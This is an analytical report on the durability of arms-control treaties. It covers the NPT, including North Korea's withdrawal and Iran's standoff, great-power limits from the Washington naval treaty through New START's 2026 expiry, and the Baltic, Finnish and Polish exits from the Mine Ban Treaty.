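India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, and neither has South Sudan, which has no nuclear programme. India objected from the start to a treaty that divided the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so India, Israel and Pakistan would have to give up their weapons to join, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991.

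The NPT regime has something like the Montreal Protocol's restriction on trade with non-parties. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members are exporting countries, has generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to states outside the treaty unless all their nuclear plants are under safeguards. This made civilian nuclear power expensive for India and Pakistan, but neither joined, because both valued their weapons more than the trade. In 2008 the group exempted India at American request. The exemption gave India access to foreign reactors without requiring it to disarm, and weakened the penalty for staying outside the treaty.

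### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, although the treaty allows only 18 months. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. Samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites that seemed to contain waste from the separation. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

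After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the treaty on 11 June 1993, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, on the grounds that it had used up all but one day of its notice in 1993.

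That arithmetic works only if suspending a notice of withdrawal pauses the notice period. If suspension cancels the notice, North Korea had to give a new one, with a new statement of the "extraordinary events" that justified it, and could not have left before April 2003. Some governments also doubted that a state could lawfully leave while it was breaching its safeguards agreement. The parties have never settled whether North Korea is still a member, and the chair has kept its nameplate out of sight at their meetings so that nobody has to rule on the question. This is probably why the United Nations counts 191 parties and Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, counts 190.

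Leaving open whether North Korea is still a member of the NPT suits the other members. If they agreed that it had left, they would be accepting that a country can build its nuclear industry inside the treaty, then withdraw and keep it. If they insisted that it was still a member, the treaty would have a nuclear-armed member that breaks its central rule. The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea do not depend on whether it is a member.

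The three months' notice required for withdrawal also did not prevent breakout. When the inspectors left, North Korea had about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs, and it tested its first bomb in October 2006. However, no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the NPT and its safeguards, according to CSIS, and North Korea, the only member that went on to test one, wanted the inspectors out first.

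### Iran

Iran has been a party to the treaty since 1970. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and IAEA reports from 2003 described many years of undeclared nuclear work. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and referred it to the Security Council the next year, and sanctions followed. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent uranium-235 in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits a year later. By 2021 it was enriching to 60 per cent, not far from the 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer.

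The NPT does not forbid enrichment, even to 60 per cent. Iran breached its safeguards agreement by not declaring nuclear material and activities at several sites and refusing to explain them fully. Most of the dates below come from the IAEA report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and activities |
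| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States bombs three on 22 June; the IAEA withdraws its inspectors |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on procedures for inspections |
| 20 November 2025 | The Board demands regular reports on Iran's uranium; Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
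| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel begin a second war and again hit nuclear sites |
| September 2026 | The Board refers Iran to the Security Council |

Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since the strikes of June 2025. They visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but nothing else, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, and that the IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about it.

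Before the first strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This contains 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities, though Iran would normally enrich it further before making weapons. The IAEA does not know where this uranium is now, and says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared material.

Iran's government says it remains a member of the treaty and keeps its commitments. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, repeated this on 1 November 2026, according to *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026), written for the Middle East Forum, an American group hostile to the Iranian government. The day before, the country's top security official had said on television that Iran might not stay in the treaty after another war. The Lebanese broadcaster Al-Manar reports that members of parliament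 have registered at least ten bills to withdraw. On 23 November the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted the head of parliament's security committee as saying that parliament could pass one very quickly if the leadership decided to leave. As of that date, Iran had given no notice of withdrawal.

Iran still has reasons to stay in the treaty. One member of the same committee warned that withdrawal would look like a decision to build a bomb and would help other countries unite against Iran. Russia, one of Iran's few partners, does not want it to leave. CSIS describes the general case of a government that regrets its predecessors' ratification but stays because expelling inspectors would reveal its plans to powerful enemies. But Iran's enemies have already attacked it twice, so it has less to fear from alarming them.

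Other governments may conclude that NPT membership does not protect them, since two nuclear-armed states bombed safeguarded plants in Iran, while nobody has bombed North Korea since it left the treaty and tested a weapon. This is a serious worry, but the earlier record is reassuring, because neither Iraq nor Syria left the NPT after Israel bombed their reactors in 1981 and 2007. Iran's case is different mainly because it already has uranium that would make a breakout much faster if it left.

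### Three conferences without agreement

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. They adopt a final document only by consensus, so any one of them can block it. Conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 ended without agreed conclusions, but *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that 2026 was the first time three in a row had failed.

In 2015 the United States rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The zone was one of the promises that accompanied the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995. In 2022 Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February, objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station.

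The 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed text. The main obstacle was a sentence in paragraph 15 of the draft, which said that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping it (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran rejected it and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that he did not have consensus and never put the text forward.

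Even without the dispute over Iran, the document would have committed the five nuclear-weapon states to very little. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was dropped from the first draft: criticism of states that expand their arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament.

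Some observers think the treaty is losing legitimacy. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) expects many other members to conclude that the five nuclear-weapon states care only about stopping the spread of weapons to others. Viet called a third failed review conference "disastrous for this regime". In October, the Arms Control Association's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) described the review process as "becoming irrelevant". At the end of November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions on all three parts of the treaty's bargain, which are disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

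On the other reading, the failures are mostly unimportant, because almost no state leaves the treaty. Each time, the conference deadlocked over one regional dispute that it had no power to resolve, and every legal obligation stayed in force afterwards. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026) argues that the treaty should not be judged by whether a conference agrees on a final document, and that a very large share of the members remain committed to it. Ankit Panda, one of five contributors to *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), calls the treaty "not broken, but bent".

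The evidence so far fits the second reading better. The regime has never adapted through its review conferences. The IAEA's Board strengthened inspections after Iraq, and a group of exporting countries tightened controls after India's test. Neither step needed the agreement of every party to the treaty. The 2010 conference adopted a 64-point plan by consensus, but the nuclear-weapon states carried out little of it, so an agreed document is also weak evidence that the regime is healthy.

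But most members do not want the bomb and would probably stay in the treaty even if they thought it unfair. The loss of legitimacy would matter for the few governments that could build a bomb and have begun to wonder whether they need one. It would also matter if Iran gave notice of withdrawal and the other members had to agree on a response. They would have three months to do so, and their next review conference is not until 2031.

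## Arms limits between rival great powers, from naval treaties to New START

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its parties to negotiate towards disarmament, but the numerical limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons came from separate treaties between the two governments. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026. The 1922 treaty that limited the battleships of five naval powers also ended.

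| Treaty | What it limited | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | 1923–1936 | Japan gave notice |
| ABM, 1972 | Missile defences | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| INF, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of a breach |
| START, 1991 | Long-range nuclear weapons | 1994–2009 | It expired, and a new treaty followed |
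| New START, 2010 | Long-range nuclear weapons | 2011–2026 | It expired, and nothing followed |

Arms limits between rivals are hard to keep because each side gives up part of the force it would use against the other. Their record therefore looks poor compared with that of treaties that have kept nearly 200 parties.

### The Washington and London naval treaties

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 ships, some of them unfinished. Japan's delegates wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage. Hughes knew that Japan would accept 60 per cent because American codebreakers were reading the delegates' cables.

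| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Battleship ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 10 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 10 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 6 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 3.3 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 3.3 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which had no inspectors, limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. With a few exceptions, its five signatories agreed not to start building any for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the Pacific.

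The Washington Naval Treaty did not limit the number of smaller warships. It allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and navies soon began building them to that size, or somewhat larger in the case of Japan and Italy. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this because Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its long trade routes, while the United States, which had few overseas bases, wanted fewer and larger ones.

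The London treaty of 1930 closed most of the gap. It allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and it capped light cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy refused these new limits, so the other three added an "escalator clause", which let any of them exceed its limits if it judged that shipbuilding by a country outside the agreement threatened its security.

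The ratio had divided the Japanese navy from the start. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation in 1921, thought it favoured Japan because, without a limit, the United States could build far more than ten ships for every six Japan built. His opponents on the naval staff thought Japan needed at least 70 per cent of American strength to defeat a fleet that had crossed the Pacific, and many officers took 60 per cent as an insult.

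The London treaty brought its Japanese opponents to power. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who had forced the treaty through, and Hamaguchi died the next year. In 1932 a group of young naval officers killed another prime minister, Inukai. By then the army had seized Manchuria, and by 1934 the navy's leaders were demanding full equality with Britain and the United States, which both countries refused.

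The Washington treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it for all five by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. A second London treaty, signed by Britain, the United States and France in March 1936, limited the size of ships and guns but set no ratios between fleets. Japan would not join or say what it was building, and in 1938 the three raised their own limit on battleships to 45,000 tons.

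Japan was building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Its designers had started work in 1934, so Japan made at least as much use of the notice period as the countries it was meant to warn.

Japan left the treaty because of domestic politics and because the ratio obstructed its plans to expand in Asia. The balance of power had not shifted in Japan's favour, and although aircraft were making battleships less important, that was not why Japan left. Katō had been right that Japan could not outbuild the United States. By 1934 the United States had not built up to its treaty limits, but in 1940 Congress authorised a 70 per cent increase in the fleet. A government can evidently leave a treaty that serves its interests if the people who understood the bargain have lost power.

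### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

A ban on missile interceptors can help deter a nuclear first strike, even though interceptors only shoot down other weapons. Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union each have 1,000 nuclear warheads, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's. The victim could still retaliate with 100, enough to deter the attack. If one side also had 100 interceptors that never missed, 900 warheads would still get through in a full attack on it. But the interceptors would stop the whole retaliation after a first strike, so striking first might begin to look safe.

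The other side's obvious answer is to build more warheads. To get 100 warheads past 100 interceptors, it needs 200 to survive a first strike. If only a tenth survive, it must have 2,000 in total, which is 1,000 more than it would need without the interceptors.

The ABM Treaty of May 1972 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from building missile defences that covered a whole country. Each side could have two sites with 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one site. The Soviet Union kept one around Moscow. The United States opened one in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it the next year because it gave too little protection for its cost. Each government used satellites to check that the other was complying.

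Michael Krepon (2021), a co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank, describes President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger as deeply ambivalent about the ban on missile defences. They accepted it because the defences did not work, Congress was divided about buying them and the Pentagon preferred to spend the money on offensive missiles. The treaty therefore constrained the United States rather little at first. It became a greater constraint as the technology improved and the ban began to rule out something many Americans wanted.

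The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also survived a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the breach for years, admitted it in 1989 and took the radar down. President Reagan, who had announced a vast missile defence programme the same year the radar was found, accused the Soviet Union of cheating but did not withdraw.

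President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the treaty ended the following June. Eric Edelman, who worked for Vice President Cheney at the time, gave a version of the official reason in a 2021 brief for CSBA, a Washington think tank. In his account, North Korea fired a long-range rocket in August 1998, shortly after a national commission had warned about such missiles. President Clinton, a Democrat, then tried to persuade Russia to amend the treaty so that the United States could build a small defence against North Korea, Iran or Iraq, and Bush withdrew after those talks failed.

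Krepon thinks opposition to the treaty within the Republican Party mattered more. Most Republican office holders had come to find it strategically and morally intolerable, and Bush took office determined to withdraw. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he could do so without political damage at home, although missile defences could not have stopped hijacked airliners. Republicans had campaigned for a national missile defence in 1994, four years before the North Korean launch, so the timing supports Krepon's account of where the pressure came from.

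But Clinton's attempt shows that the missile threat also worried people who wanted to keep the treaty. The threat explains why the United States wanted different terms, but not why Bush withdrew instead of negotiating further to amend the treaty, as the two sides had done in 1974. Old opposition to the treaty and a changed balance of power explain that choice. Russia was weak, so Bush could withdraw with few consequences. As Krepon puts it, equality with Russia had become a fiction that survived only in treaty numbers.

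The consequences of the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty came slowly. In May 2002, Presidents Bush and Putin agreed to reduce each country's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. In June, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia renounced START II, which had never entered into force and would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Krepon calls the withdrawal's immediate effect negligible, partly because the new American interceptors had technical problems. But in 2018 Putin presented several exotic nuclear weapons, including an underwater drone and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to the withdrawal.

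### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe from Soviet territory. NATO had no equivalent on land. It decided to station new American missiles in Europe while also offering talks on removing both sides' missiles. The Soviet delegation walked out when the American missiles arrived in 1983 and returned in 1985. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty in December 1987.

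The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A complete ban is easier to check than a quota, because finding a single missile after the deadline proves a violation.

For the first time, the Soviet Union let American inspectors examine its missile sites in person. They counted the missiles at the start, watched them being destroyed and could visit listed sites at short notice for the next thirteen years. Each side also kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled the SS-20's, so the Americans measured the containers that left it and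 eventually X-rayed some of them.

The inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided. According to CSBA, Russia decided around 2008 to develop missiles with ranges the treaty banned, including the 9M729, a land-based cruise missile. American intelligence officials later said that Russia had tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships, and then at short range from a mobile launcher. Neither test looked like a violation on its own. Even if inspections had continued, they might have missed this, because inspectors could visit only listed sites. Russia said the 9M729's range was 480 kilometres and accused the United States of its own breaches. Its main complaint was that launchers at the American missile defence base in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

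Russia had been unhappy with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty for some time. The defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, in 2007 that Russia wanted intermediate-range missiles in the south and east to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Gates answered, "You are on your own." That October the two governments invited all other countries to join the ban, and none accepted. China had little reason to join. The American admiral Harry Harris told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of the missiles in China's land-based force would violate the treaty if the country were a party.

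Russia's reasons for cheating instead of leaving can only be inferred, but if it had given notice, it would have taken the blame for ending the treaty and freed the United States to put missiles back in Europe.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and it withdrew in August 2019. Russia's cheating triggered the withdrawal, and China's missiles had weakened both parties' interest in repairing the treaty. Some analysts suspect that China was the real reason and the violation a convenient excuse, and the United States did test a land-based cruise missile of a forbidden range only 16 days after the treaty ended. But two American administrations had spent more than five years trying to get Russia to comply, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates had turned down a chance to discard the treaty jointly with Russia. After the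 treaty ended, Russia declared a moratorium on deploying such missiles, fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, and ended the moratorium in August 2025.

### START and New START

Unlike the 1972 interim agreement, the START treaty of 1991 counted warheads as well as launchers. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. When it expired in December 2009, fifteen years after it entered into force, the two governments were already negotiating a successor. They signed the new treaty in April 2010, and it entered into force the following February.

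New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. Each bomber counted as one warhead regardless of how many it carried, so the actual number of deployed weapons could exceed 1,550. The limits did not cover stored warheads or Russia's large stock of short-range nuclear weapons.

Under New START, every missile and bomber had an identification number. Twice a year, the United States and Russia exchanged lists of where these were, and they notified each other whenever one moved or changed status. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to check the lists. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, so inspectors at a missile base picked a missile, had its crew open the nose, and counted the warheads under their covers. By early 2023, the two sides had carried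 out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices.

New START's ten-year term was close to ending in 2020. The Trump administration wanted a broader agreement that covered all warheads and included China, but the talks failed. Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty for the full five years in February 2021, two days before it was due to expire. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, complained that Biden "gave it up for free". Twenty-six senators had voted against New START in 2010, compared with only two against the ABM Treaty. Any new treaty after 2026 would again need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

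Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to readmit inspectors. Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) lists unsatisfactory implementation of some of the treaty's terms among the reasons. The treaty's exit clause allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but not suspension, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023) reported that a senior Russian diplomat said in March that Russia had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces. The United States began withholding its own data. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits and keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate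 1988 agreement.

Earlier governments had kept arms control separate from their other disputes. In May 1972 the United States mined the North Vietnamese harbour of Haiphong, which Soviet ships used, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, still signed the ABM Treaty later that month. By contrast, Putin justified suspending New START in 2023 partly by citing American support for Ukraine, including help he said the United States had given with attacks on Russian bomber bases.

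In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump told reporters this sounded like a good idea, but sent no formal reply. In January he said, "If it expires, it expires," and added that he would like a better agreement that included a couple of other countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026) reports that on 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, he rejected an extension and called it badly negotiated and "grossly violated". Russia had certainly violated the inspection provisions. It is unclear whether it had also exceeded the limits, though the State Department had said it may have done so by a small number of warheads during 2024.

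American opponents of the treaty argued that it kept the United States from deploying enough weapons to deter both Russia and China, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020. China now has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. China's growth changed how the United States weighed the treaty. The treaty's fixed term forced a decision in February 2026, and by then Russia's suspension had already ended the inspections, which were the treaty's main value to the United States.

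### What both sides have done since the expiry

Russia's foreign ministry announced that the parties were "no longer bound by any obligations", as TASS reported. Within a week, the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to New START's limits as long as the United States did, according to Al Jazeera's *Russia says it will stick to limits of expired nuclear treaty*. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked.

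It is uncertain whether the United States has kept to the limits. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported within days of the expiry that the navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* describes this only as an option. The navy had closed four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines to comply with New START. If it reopened all 56 and put the maximum of eight warheads on each missile, it could add 448, or 29 per cent of the old warhead limit. The United States had 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed, when it last published its figures in 2023, so reopening even one tube would exceed that limit unless it retired another launcher or bomber.

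The US Air Force has said it is ready, if ordered, to put more than one warhead on its 400 land-based Minuteman missiles and to restore the nuclear role of 30 B-52 bombers. Neither step needs new missiles or factories, because the United States and Russia both kept spare warheads in storage. New START reduced the number of weapons ready for use but left both countries able to return to a larger force quickly.

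Talks on a successor to New START have not started. Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said in June that Moscow saw some signals of American interest but that there was no dialogue, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

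On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. Trump told them that their three countries were uniquely placed to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Their joint declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but contains no limits or timetable. The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds for expecting formal talks with the United States, with or without China, according to Kommersant. A week after the summit Putin's adviser Yuri Ushakov told reporters that no three-way consultations were planned, though diplomats could arrange further steps themselves, according to the Russian news agency Bashinform.

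The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that Russia and the United States still use several Cold War risk-reduction measures, including advance notice of missile launches and crisis centres staffed day and night. It also discusses the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis's suggestion that China could voluntarily accept New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, since it would probably stay below the limit even if it loaded every launcher it has. The promise would therefore not constrain China at first, and no one would be able to verify it.

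### Had the treaties done their work?

A treaty between rivals that ends after 15 or 30 years may still have served its purpose. Krepon argues that arms control took only about three decades to create the conditions for a lasting nuclear peace, and he credits it with at least half of that success. By CSBA's figures, total stockpiles peaked at about 36,000 American and 40,000 Soviet warheads. They are now a small fraction of that.

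It is impossible to check whether arms control deserves as much credit as Krepon gives it, and some of the largest reductions happened without a treaty. In 1991 and 1992, American, Soviet and Russian leaders announced in turn that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons. By one estimate, they took about 17,000 out of service without inspections. The end of the Cold War made those cuts possible, and it must also have made the treaties of those years easier to keep.

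The argument is more convincing for the series of nuclear treaties than for any one of them. From October 1972 until February 2026, at least one treaty limited the two countries' strategic forces, although no single treaty lasted more than about 31 years. When START expired in 2009, a new agreement replaced it within 14 months. In Krasner's terms, the rules changed while the regime continued. But when New START expired in 2026, the two governments were not negotiating a successor, so the regime ended along with the treaty.

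One way to judge whether a treaty was still needed when it ended is to look at what governments did next. The Washington treaty ended a naval race between Britain and the United States that never resumed, but Japan began the battleship *Yamato* within a year of the treaty's lapse and went to war with both countries in 1941. The INF Treaty removed the missiles that had frightened Europe in the 1980s and kept the continent largely free of them for a generation, but Russia then built new ones while it was still a party. After the ABM Treaty ended, the United States built only a few dozen interceptors, and many years passed before Russia showed the weapons it had designed in response.

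New START is the hardest of these treaties to defend as having finished its job. Trump says he wants a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty, and Putin offered to keep the old limits, so neither claims limits have become unnecessary. It is too early to know what the two governments will do now that they are free of the limits, and without inspections or data exchanges, other countries may find out late.

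## The Mine Ban Treaty and the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The arms treaties between great powers ended when one of those powers no longer wanted them. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, and no country left it for more than 26 years after it entered into force. Then, between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew. All five border Russia, which was in its fourth year of full-scale war against Ukraine.

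### A ban negotiated by the willing

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person touches it or comes close, whether a soldier or a child. Governments first regulated these mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 United Nations treaty whose parties decide by consensus. Its rules covered marking mines, removing them and dropping them from the air. The parties tightened these rules in 1996 but did not agree on a ban.

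The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six private organisations had founded in 1992, wanted a complete ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed the consensus forum by inviting any willing government to return to Ottawa within 14 months and sign one. A total of 122 countries signed the treaty in December 1997, and it entered into force in March 1999. The United States stayed out because it wanted to keep mines to defend South Korea.

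Countries that wanted exceptions had no veto over the text, so the ban is strict. Parties promise never to use, make, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances". They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. They cannot join with reservations. But this way of negotiating left out several of the countries most likely to use mines. Estonia, for example, never had Russia's promise on mines, whereas Chile gets Argentina's promise in return for its own under the nuclear treaty.

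Many governments gave up little when they joined. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals* (2025) points out that many parties faced no serious threat of invasion at the time, or had allies outside the treaty who could still lay mines. The treaty was shallow for these countries, by the standard of Downs and colleagues, until their security worsened.

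### What the treaty achieved

Ninety-four parties have destroyed a total of more than 55 million mines, and 157 of the current 162 say they have no stockpile. These figures are from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the campaign's latest annual report. Greece and Ukraine missed their 2008 and 2010 deadlines and still have stocks.

Clearance has been slower. Thirty-two parties have removed all known mines from their territory, most recently Croatia in March 2026. In 2014 the parties set a goal of finishing everywhere by 2025, but only five more countries had done so by the time the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) went to press.

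The Mine Ban Treaty has no standing inspectorate like the Chemical Weapons Convention's, so campaigners do much of the monitoring, using public information and a network of local researchers. They are open about being advocates, but their reports are still the main source on compliance.

The treaty may also have restrained the United States. Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that for decades the country produced no new antipersonnel mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. But the US ban on exporting them dates from 1992, before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot be the only reason.

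Casualty figures are a poor measure of what the treaty has done. Mines and other unexploded weapons killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, which are outside the treaty. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to new mines, particularly in Myanmar, and to returning refugees in Syria. But Myanmar's count fell from 2,029 to 1,891 between the campaign's last two reports. Syria's rose by 587, which is 90 per cent of the worldwide increase, as people went home to land that was already contaminated, and the five withdrawals played no part in this.

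### The exits

Before leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over an area. Willing states had also negotiated this 2008 treaty outside the consensus forum. Norway and Lithuania were the only NATO members bordering Russia that had joined it. Lithuanian officials said they needed to deter an invasion and to operate alongside allies that use cluster munitions. They also cited improvements in the weapons and other countries' failure to join. The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, and the International Committee of the Red Cross called it unprecedented.

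Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said security in the region had fundamentally deteriorated and their armies needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in weapons. On 1 April Finland's prime minister announced that his country would prepare to leave too. He said Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be able to prepare for a change.

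| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left | Plans for antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Talks with Poland and Ukraine about production |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Wartime use in a joint Baltic defence line |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Purchase, reportedly with EU money |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million, with production from 2028 |
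| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | About 14.7 million from Polish manufacturers |

It is not clear that the armies had asked to withdraw. In January 2024, Latvia's military assessed whether to leave the treaty and advised against it. Its commander said that more modern weapons could do the same job, and that mines work poorly against mechanised infantry and need constant watching. In December 2024, three months before the ministers' statement, Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that the country could defend itself without leaving. Finland's defence forces said in 2022 that they did not consider the mines a critical capability.

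The best military argument for mines is that they slow an attacker and steer him towards places where artillery and drones can hit him. ICDS, an Estonian defence think tank, cites the deep Russian minefields that helped stop Ukraine's offensive in 2023. But those minefields also contained anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, so they do not show how much the banned anti-personnel mines contributed. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International complained that nobody had produced data on this while Poland was deciding to leave, according to *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* on the Polish defence news site Portal Obronny. The governments may have cared more about the signal that leaving would send. The four ministers said it would show that their countries were prepared to use every necessary measure to defend themselves.

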